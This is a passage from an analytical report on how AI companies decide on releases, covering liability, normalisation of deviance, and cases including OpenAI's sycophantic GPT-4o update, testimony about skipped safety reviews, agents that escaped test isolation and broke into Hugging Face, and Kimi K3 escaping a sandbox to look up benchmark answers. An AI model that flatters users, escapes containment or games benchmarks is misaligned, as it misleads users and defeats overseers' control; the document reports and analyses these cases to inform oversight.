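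The company in the last row misjudges what the tests can find. It already bears all the harm, and a court would have to charge it more than three times the damage before the delay looked worthwhile. It needs a better estimate, perhaps from outside experts or from employees who do not report to the launch manager. The company in the third row needs both remedies, because either one alone would leave its decision unchanged.

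The two problems affect each other. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out how large the risk is, so liability can improve judgement. But it can also discourage staff from writing down a worrying estimate that a court might later read. Pressure may also distort the estimates. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports practitioners' descriptions of workplaces that reward speed and measurable results, and interprets them as "bounded ethical rationality", in which deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets narrow people's moral reasoning. On that view, a product manager who knows that the tests matter may come to believe that they don't, because that belief makes her job easier. The interviews are consistent with this effect but do not measure it.

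An investigator could try to tell the two problems apart by checking what the company believed before launch. If the company had estimated the fall in risk at three points in an internal memo and shipped anyway, its incentives were probably to blame. If every memo gave a figure of half a point, she would have to find out where that figure came from.

Competition makes delay more expensive. If a rival launches during the eight weeks and wins customers who never come back, the delay might cost the company €35 million. Then even a company that bears all the harm and estimates the risk correctly will ship without waiting. Yet much of that €35 million goes to the rival, so society does not lose it. A rule that makes both companies test would remove this part of the cost, whereas a voluntary promise by one of them would not.

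A start-up with €50 million in assets can pay at most 5% of the harm before it goes bankrupt, however much it legally owes. The tests would save it at most €1.5 million, so liability alone cannot make it delay, although an insurer that based its premium on the tests might.

### Deliberate calculation and normalisation of deviance

Researchers who study organisational failure have a theory for each of these problems. In the "amoral calculator" theory, decision-makers knowingly break a safety norm when they judge that they will gain more than they lose. The company that ships because it bears only a fifth of the harm fits this theory.

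The other theory is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because nothing has gone wrong so far. The people involved sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and takes four mechanisms behind such failures from her work and later research.

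On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The first mechanism, production pressure, had affected decisions long before that night. The launch had already been delayed several times, and pressure to keep to the schedule had gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had good reason to worry but could not prove that the launch was unsafe.

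NASA also drew false assurance from past success. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings in earlier years, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The eight-week example shows how weak such evidence is. Suppose a company thinks the risk of disaster per launch is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, and then completes ten launches without a disaster. The chance of ten safe launches is 90% if the risk is 1% and 66% if it is 4%. The company should therefore raise its probability for the lower risk only from 50% to about 58%.

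Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and hierarchy keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing how its departures from the norm add up. An engineer may know about one eroded seal while a manager sees only a summary in which the risk is rated acceptable.

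The fourth mechanism is that oversight loses its independence when overseers grow too close to the people they oversee. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same chain of managers that was under pressure to launch, so they depended on the people whose decision they were checking.

Deliberate calculation explains the Challenger launch less well. NASA itself bore much of the loss, including its crew, its shuttle and its reputation, and waiting for a warmer day would have done it far less harm. If its managers had believed the engineers' warnings, they would hardly have gone ahead. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because people who approve a fatal launch have a strong reason to say afterwards that they thought it was safe.

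### Whether the theory fits AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at frontier AI companies. Commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China create the production pressure. Good benchmark scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe give false assurance. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, so their warnings may carry little weight. The companies also write, apply and enforce many of their own safety policies, and outsiders struggle to check the results because expertise is concentrated inside the companies.

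The mapping is plausible, but "erosion" is an odd word for the last point, because outside oversight of frontier AI was weak from the start. "Deviance" has a similar problem. NASA departed from norms it had already set, while AI companies often have no mature norm to depart from. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and argue that it makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. They may be right, but then the danger is that companies never set a sound standard, and showing that requires different evidence from showing a gradual decline.

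A more serious weakness is the choice of cases. Besides Challenger, Barkett and colleagues examine the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because the cases ended in disaster. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 organisations show all four mechanisms, and that 1% of those 900 and 1% of the other 100 suffer a disaster. Nine of the ten disasters would occur in organisations with the mechanisms, so a researcher who studied only disasters might conclude that the mechanisms cause them, even though they make no difference to the risk.

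Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how normalisation works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalisation in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare, which supports the claim that it is common. But if it is common and disasters are rare, finding it in an AI company is weak evidence of how close that company is to a disaster. A better test would compare organisations that failed with similar ones that did not, and count the launches where managers overruled engineers' objections and nothing went wrong.

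Rockets and AI models also differ. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but perhaps nobody can tell whether a model's strange answer is a warning or ordinary behaviour. AI companies also employ many people who worry openly about catastrophe, more than NASA did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that hidden flaws are harder to correct and that awareness does not help if the organisation stays the same. Both replies are reasonable, but if the theory treats visible warnings, invisible warnings and public concern as all compatible with drift, it needs to specify some observation that would count against it.

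AI companies publish safety frameworks, which state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and sometimes revise them. One proposed test uses these revisions to tell whether companies are learning or normalising deviance. If they are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the wording should become more permissive.

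Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of such frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts omitted or only vaguely described 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company may weaken a commitment because it found the original badly calibrated, or may change what it discloses without changing what it does.

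The difference in disclosure bears on the choice between the two theories. Structural secrecy would explain why companies overlook some changes but, as Zhu notes, not why they would overlook more of the unfavourable ones. That pattern fits better with organisations whose public commitments differ from their practice, and perhaps with deliberate calculation. But a drafter who now sees a weaker commitment as normal may also leave the change out because she considers it only a clarification.

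Zhu did not test the timing of revisions, which will be hard to interpret. If an important rival model appears every two weeks, every revision will come shortly after a rival's release, whatever prompted it. Researchers would need internal records of why a company made each change, or enough revisions to compare periods with many rival releases to periods with few.

Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone would be enough, because normalisation happens among people who follow the rules. They recommend that safety staff report outside the management chain responsible for a launch and have the power to stop it. Managers would have to answer objections in writing. Before a launch, staff would imagine that it had failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Each stage of a release would require fresh evidence of safety, beyond the absence of an accident at the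 previous stage. These remedies depend less on the Challenger analogy than the diagnosis does, because they would help the company that underestimates the value of its tests even if nothing like Challenger is under way. They would do less for the company that knows the risk and bears only a fifth of it, unless its safety staff could stop a launch that its owners wanted.

### When safety pays

A company may also delay out of self-interest. The company that expects to pay for a fifth of the harm would lose €200 million in the worst case. If it would also lose more than about €333 million in business, staff and reputation, the eight-week delay would be worth its cost.

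Customers can change the decision before any harm occurs. If they would pay €12 million more in total for a model that had passed the extra tests, the delay would cost only €4 million, and the company that bears a fifth of the harm would wait. The company that bears all of the harm but thinks the tests are nearly useless would also wait, because its customers value them. Customer demand can therefore help solve both an incentive problem and a judgement problem.

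There is some evidence that such arguments work inside companies. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, efforts to make models explainable gained support once customers visibly asked for explainability. Staff also persuade leaders by pointing to the company's reputation and to existing or expected laws. One person whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offers to help it make a better product. This works when safety and performance go together, which may be more often than teams expect. Another interviewee often heard the fear that ethics recommendations would make models less accurate, but had not seen this happen.

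Employees have commercial power because skilled engineers are expensive to replace, and the 2018 protest at Google showed that they can sometimes use it. However, keeping staff is not among the four main arguments for responsible AI work that Deng and colleagues found. Resignations can also backfire, because if the people most worried about safety leave first, fewer people will object to the next launch.

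Several studies in the review warn that justifying responsible AI by its profitability can turn it into a branding exercise, in which companies adopt the practices that suit their business and neglect the rest. Customers who pay for a tested model may be paying for the certificate rather than for safety. Loss of reputation, like liability, penalizes a company only for harms that somebody traces to it.

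A company may reduce its commercial risk without reducing the harm. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people connected with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One, who worked on business software that rates suppliers for risk, said that revenue had to come first and that most companies acted because of investors. Another pointed out that a corporation can lower its own risk by avoiding a dangerous supplier, which does not help the people who work there. Similarly, the company that sells the fraud tool can protect itself with a contract that makes its customer, the city, responsible for every wrong flag, without changing the threshold.

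## Release decisions at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, seldom explain how they decided to release one. Outsiders usually learn about a decision after it has gone wrong and the company explains itself, or when somebody sues and staff have to testify. The known cases are therefore mostly decisions that went wrong, and the people who describe them often have a stake in how those decisions are seen. But these cases include the product's name and a date, and sometimes a known objection, which interviews with anonymous developers rarely provide.

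### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, a model people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. By Sunday, staff could see that the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

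OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

The doubts came from expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model. Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged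 sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

The favourable user data were weak evidence on this question. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of what users like. In this update, OpenAI had also begun to use a similar measure of user approval, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

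Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of the others. A good result then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of the others. If their unease and the A/B result are otherwise unrelated, the two together raise the probability to 40%. These figures are invented, but as long as sycophantic updates do better in A/B tests than other updates, a good result cannot offset the testers' unease.

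Nobody had to show that the update was free of such problems, while the testers had only an impression to offer as a reason for stopping it. Engineers who doubted the Challenger launch were in a similar position, though with far more at stake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

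OpenAI believably describes the decision as an error of judgement. But user approval and frequent use are also good for business, so a company that cared mostly about growth would probably have made the same choice. OpenAI did not say who approved the launch or how many testers had doubts, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

Most of the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch had covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception had mostly served to track progress. The company now committed to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

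The commitment to act on qualitative evidence is the most important of these changes, because the new sycophancy test can only catch a problem OpenAI already knows about. It is also the hardest to enforce, because testers will often feel that something is slightly off, and managers still have to decide when that feeling is strong enough to stop a launch.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). It produced sworn testimony about how OpenAI approved its models, but both sides had selected that testimony to win a case that wasn't about those approvals.

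Musk called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team that prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can). She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

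Her admission about the risk makes her testimony more credible, because it did not help the side that had called her. It also doesn't defeat her argument. If a company skips a review only when a model seems harmless, the company will rarely suffer for it, and staff may come to regard the review as optional. Normalisation of deviance typically begins this way. But one early deployment does not establish that OpenAI habitually skipped reviews.

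The case also shows a limit of internal safety boards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, put the model into use, so OpenAI's board could protect people in India only if Microsoft waited for its decision. A company that shares its models with partners therefore needs a contract or technical control that makes them wait.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had wrongly said the company's lawyers had decided another model did not need to go through the safety board. When asked whether she understood him to have been telling the truth, she answered "No". She also said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management.

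If Murati is right, this was a more serious failure than the deployment in India, because a chief executive who misstates what the lawyers decided can stop the procedure from working without formally overruling anyone. A partner that launches too early may have misunderstood the procedure. But Murati's deposition is her own account of a disputed event, not a court's finding.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on non-profit organisations. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony concerns how a board should respond to such conduct and is not evidence that it occurred.

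OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure. Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that it was designed to withstand pressure from investors but relied on managers to keep it informed. She and her colleagues came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was soon reinstated and she resigned. On her account, the board lacked reliable information, and it turned out to have less authority than its formal powers suggested.

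Campbell herself had signed the staff letter that called for Altman's return. She told the jury that she had feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She became more critical after Altman returned, worrying that the new directors had less experience of safety. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her that it would dissolve her team. It offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

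In response to her testimony, OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood that developing AI required enormous computing power, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but not that the mission necessarily did. The lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's AI company.

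That comparison does more to weaken Musk's claim to be the defender of safety than to help OpenAI. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". TechCrunch notes that OpenAI does publish evaluations and a safety framework. But a company can be more transparent than xAI and still break its own rules about who must review a model.

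OpenAI also attacked Musk's motives, arguing that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had testified that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to anyone who hoped to profit from it, but he later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. His motives are relevant to whether he deserved to win but have little bearing on what Campbell or Murati saw.

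The case was about whether OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charitable mission. A verdict on that question does not decide whether GPT-4 was safe to deploy in India or whether Altman misled Murati, so the testimony on those two points has to be judged on its own merits.

### California's allegations against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

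The incident occurred during tests of experimental models, so a safety board that reviewed only launches would have acted too late. For models that can act on other computers, the decision to run a test may need its own review.

OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in. The dispute is over what the company knew beforehand, how well it prepared and what it told the public. No court has ruled on California's allegations, which the table lists alongside OpenAI's public statements.

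| Subject | California's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring | Models bypassed its isolation controls; it has since tightened isolation and internet access and added monitoring |
| Warnings | It ignored warning signs, and the attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and the suit appears to single OpenAI out |
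| Openness | It misled the public about its safety practices | It has published detailed technical and independent reports |

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The word "foreseeable" comes from the complaint, as quoted in Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri gave most of the company's answer to the Associated Press, which published it in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment (models acting against their developers' instructions or goals) seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

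Pusateri's point about other labs could help or hurt OpenAI. If all the major labs struggle to control their agents, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But a problem that the whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee, and California needs to show that this one was foreseeable.

The most specific allegation in California's complaint is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the incidents. It may have concealed the rest, or it may have found some after its public reports or left out minor ones. The dates and severity of the undisclosed incidents would help a court decide between these explanations.

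Bonta has accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", in a newsletter that The News International quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office makes a similar accusation in a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users. Both accusations describe deliberate calculation. To prove it, the attorneys general would need evidence that managers believed a warning when they approved the tests or the product, not just that they ignored it.

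If California wins, the fines may matter less than the other remedies. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, far too little to change how a frontier company tests its models. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could work even if the company still expected to gain from testing with weaker safeguards.

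### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

Some companies have given up performance for safety. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, and it published a comparison with a version trained with that material.

Moonshot had found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit known flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The scores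 below come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed in three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. A user might recover the loss by making more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of them in five attempts, compared with the 90.5% that the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help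 less than this, but the reduction still seems modest.

Moonshot had good reason to act before the release, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. The developer of an open model is also less able to monitor its use or update its safeguards. Removing a skill in training therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps first and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so it had up to 12 days to reverse the decision to publish them.

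The commercial sacrifice was probably small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and clearly above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Customers who want an AI programmer lost little, but people who want to find flaws in their own software lost something. Moonshot itself argues that open models help such defenders, particularly with old code that few people inspect.

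Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers had reported that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their evaluations. In August, K3 drew attention when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. A week before the announcement, China proposed to ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The proposal gave Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models worldwide, a reason to show restraint.

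The cuts are just as useful to the people they protect, but for these reasons the case is a poor guide to what Moonshot would do if safety meant losing many customers and no government was watching. The case also shows that a company in a highly competitive market can partly remove a dangerous skill and remain among the leading developers, which weakens the excuse that competition makes such choices impossible.

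### When safeguards depend on competitors

Moonshot aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it justified the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By this reasoning, how much danger is acceptable in a model depends on what competitors have already released.

Some American companies have written the same idea into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks, allows the company to lower its requirements for the relevant type of risk if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change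 and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since its contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 revision went further and separated the measures Anthropic intends to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

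The case for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm once another company has released a similar model without one. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and that the first unprotected model raises it to 10%. A second raises it only to 10.5%, because most attackers already have what they need. Safeguards would therefore prevent nine percentage points of risk on the first model but only half a point on the second. If they are expensive or drive customers to the unprotected competitor, the second company can reasonably ask whether they are still worth it.

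A company that admits in advance that competition may lead it to weaken its commitments is arguably more honest than one that makes an absolute promise and quietly drops it when a rival catches up. OpenAI's duty to announce a change is valuable because Zhu found that companies often fail to disclose how they have weakened their commitments. An absolute promise may also do little good if its only effect is that the most careful company falls behind and loses its influence.

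But half a percentage point is small only in relative terms. For a harm of €10 billion, it adds €50 million of expected damage a year. Because the clause applies to each company's decision separately, ten companies that each add half a point could each plausibly describe their own share as not meaningful, even though together they would raise the risk by five points.

The least careful company can also end up setting the standard for the rest. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 80, 70 and 60 for strictness, and a fourth company releases a similar model with safeguards that score 20. If the others only had to stay stricter than the fourth, they could all drop to just above 20. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds, and it does so just when a competitor's launch gives it the strongest commercial reason to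 loosen its safeguards.

Moonshot's comparison is also weak because it sets an open model against closed ones. The owner of a closed model can watch for attacks and block the attackers. Attackers can use an open model with the same ability without that supervision, so releasing it adds danger even if it adds no new capability. Moonshot's reasoning would also allow an open model to follow closed ones some months after they acquired a new skill, however dangerous the skill was. Maier also points out that the comparison relies on Moonshot's internal test, so outsiders cannot check whether K3.1 Pro is behind.

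A company would avoid these problems by setting an absolute limit, under which it will not release a model with a specified capability without certain safeguards, whatever other companies do. The limit would put the company at a greater disadvantage whenever its rivals ignored it. A rule that applied to all developers would reduce that disadvantage, but the EU's code of practice, for example, is voluntary.

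By Moonshot's own figures, a comparison with competitors supported caution in October 2026. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model, but would have scored above it without the cuts. But if DeepSeek or another company publishes an open model that solves 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could leave the hacking data in its next model without extending the frontier itself.

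## Legal duties aimed at the decision process

To cap the hacking ability of AI models, a legislature would have to choose a test and a maximum score, which new models could make obsolete within months. It could instead require each company to set its own limit in advance, test its models against it and justify every release to a supervisor. Frontier AI companies already face duties of this kind in the European Union and California. From December 2027, the AI Act will impose related duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as the invented city's fraud detector, and on some organisations that use them.

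### When to regulate a firm's planning

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. It can prescribe a technology, such as a guard on a machine, or set a standard for results, such as a limit on bacteria in meat. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage. Food safety law, for example, makes producers work out where contamination could occur, decide how to control it and keep records that an inspector can check.

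Coglianese and Lazer argue that a technical rule works best when firms are similar, since one solution then suits them all. A standard for results works best when the government can measure them, and liability depends on whether a court can trace harm to its cause. Management-based regulation makes sense when firms vary and results are hard to measure, because firms then know far more than the government about their own risks.

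Many AI systems fit this description. Suppose a law required at least 30% of a fraud tool's flags to be correct. In the invented city, where 2% of claims are fraudulent, the tool would fail at the lower of the two thresholds (setting A) because only 14% of its flags would be correct. In a city where 10% of claims are fraudulent, the same tool with the same error rates would reach 47% and pass. Yet it would flag one in ten honest claimants in both cities. A duty to assess the harm to claimants before each use is more likely to reveal this problem, if somebody does the assessment properly.

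Firms have a reason to plan properly if a bad plan would hurt them. A meat producer that poisons its customers loses them, whereas a software company loses little when its tool flags an honest claimant, because its customer is the city. A firm whose interests conflict with the public's may write a good plan and ignore it, and a regulator without technical staff may not notice.

A technical rule is better when a cheap precaution works for everyone, because inspectors can check it easily. The AI Act's requirement that generative systems mark their output as artificial is roughly such a rule. Liability is better when victims can identify the firm that harmed them and that firm can afford to pay, because it then has a reason to find precautions that no regulator thought of.

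In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker develops the related idea of meta-regulation, in which the state regulates how companies regulate themselves. She wants companies to examine their own conduct and outsiders to be able to check and challenge that process. An inspector who follows Coglianese and Lazer might check that the fraud tool's risk plan is complete, while one who follows Parker would also ask how the company finds out that a plan was bad and what it then changes.

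### The company or the model

Lawmakers also have to decide whether these duties apply to a model or to the company that builds it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for such models. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, most of which would no longer be among the most advanced.

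A company is a more stable target for regulation than a model. The company also decides how many safety staff to hire, whom they report to and how securely to run its tests. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale do not cover these decisions, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. An engineer's willingness to object depends on how her employer treats objectors, which does not change with each model.

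A company's size is a poor measure of the danger it poses. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a powerful model, and a large company may make hundreds of harmless products. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, therefore considers both the computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the law covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and sets stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up with no revenue would escape the stricter requirements.

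The case for regulating the company is weaker for ordinary high-risk systems. A fraud detector is dangerous because of what a city does with it, and the same software might be harmless if it only sorted letters. The AI Act sensibly starts from how such systems are used, although many of its duties concern how the provider works.

### What each duty can change

In the eight-week delay example, a company waited only if the tests would save it more money than it would lose by waiting. Legal duties can change different parts of that calculation.

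| Part of the decision | Legal tool | What it can change in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI literacy (Article 4) | The fall in risk that staff expect from more tests |
| Foresight | Risk management (Article 9) and fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The expected fall in risk and the estimated size of the harm |
| Reasons and authority | EU code of practice | It rules out a release while the risk is unacceptable, whatever the delay costs |
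| Dissent | Whistleblower protection | The share of the harm the company expects to pay for, because outsiders are more likely to learn the cause |
| Incentives | Fines and liability | The cost of skipping the tests and the share of the harm the company bears |

### Knowledge and foresight

The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the European Union weakened in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. The software company might therefore teach its data scientists about unreliable fraud labels, and the city might teach its case handlers that most flags under setting A are wrong.

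Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says in *AI literacy* that companies need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends that they record the content, length and participants of any training, partly because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

Such records show who attended a course but not what they learned. Most engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues did not follow the technical advice they received, yet an employer could list the same advice as a literacy measure. A better check, which Article 4 does not require, would be to give a data scientist an old dataset with a known flaw and see whether she finds it.

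Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). It must also consider what it learns after release. For the fraud tool, foreseeable misuse would include a case handler treating a flag as proof and stopping a payment without reading the file.

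The article also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. This is a sensible response to the developers who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit and then picked the ones that made their systems look good. But the Act does not specify how long beforehand, so a provider might write down its criteria after an informal trial has shown which ones the tool will pass. An inspector could look for a dated entry in the code repository that recorded the criteria before anyone had seen results.

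Under Article 10, the provider's data practices must also address its assumptions about what the data measure. The data scientist would have to consider whether "fraud" in an old record meant a forged payslip or a late letter. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions to the city must describe known circumstances that could put rights at risk. Together, these duties could give the manager who sets the threshold some of what only the data scientist knew.

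But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The decision to look for fraud instead of simplifying a difficult form is the city's, so the company can manage its own risks perfectly without anyone reconsidering that decision.

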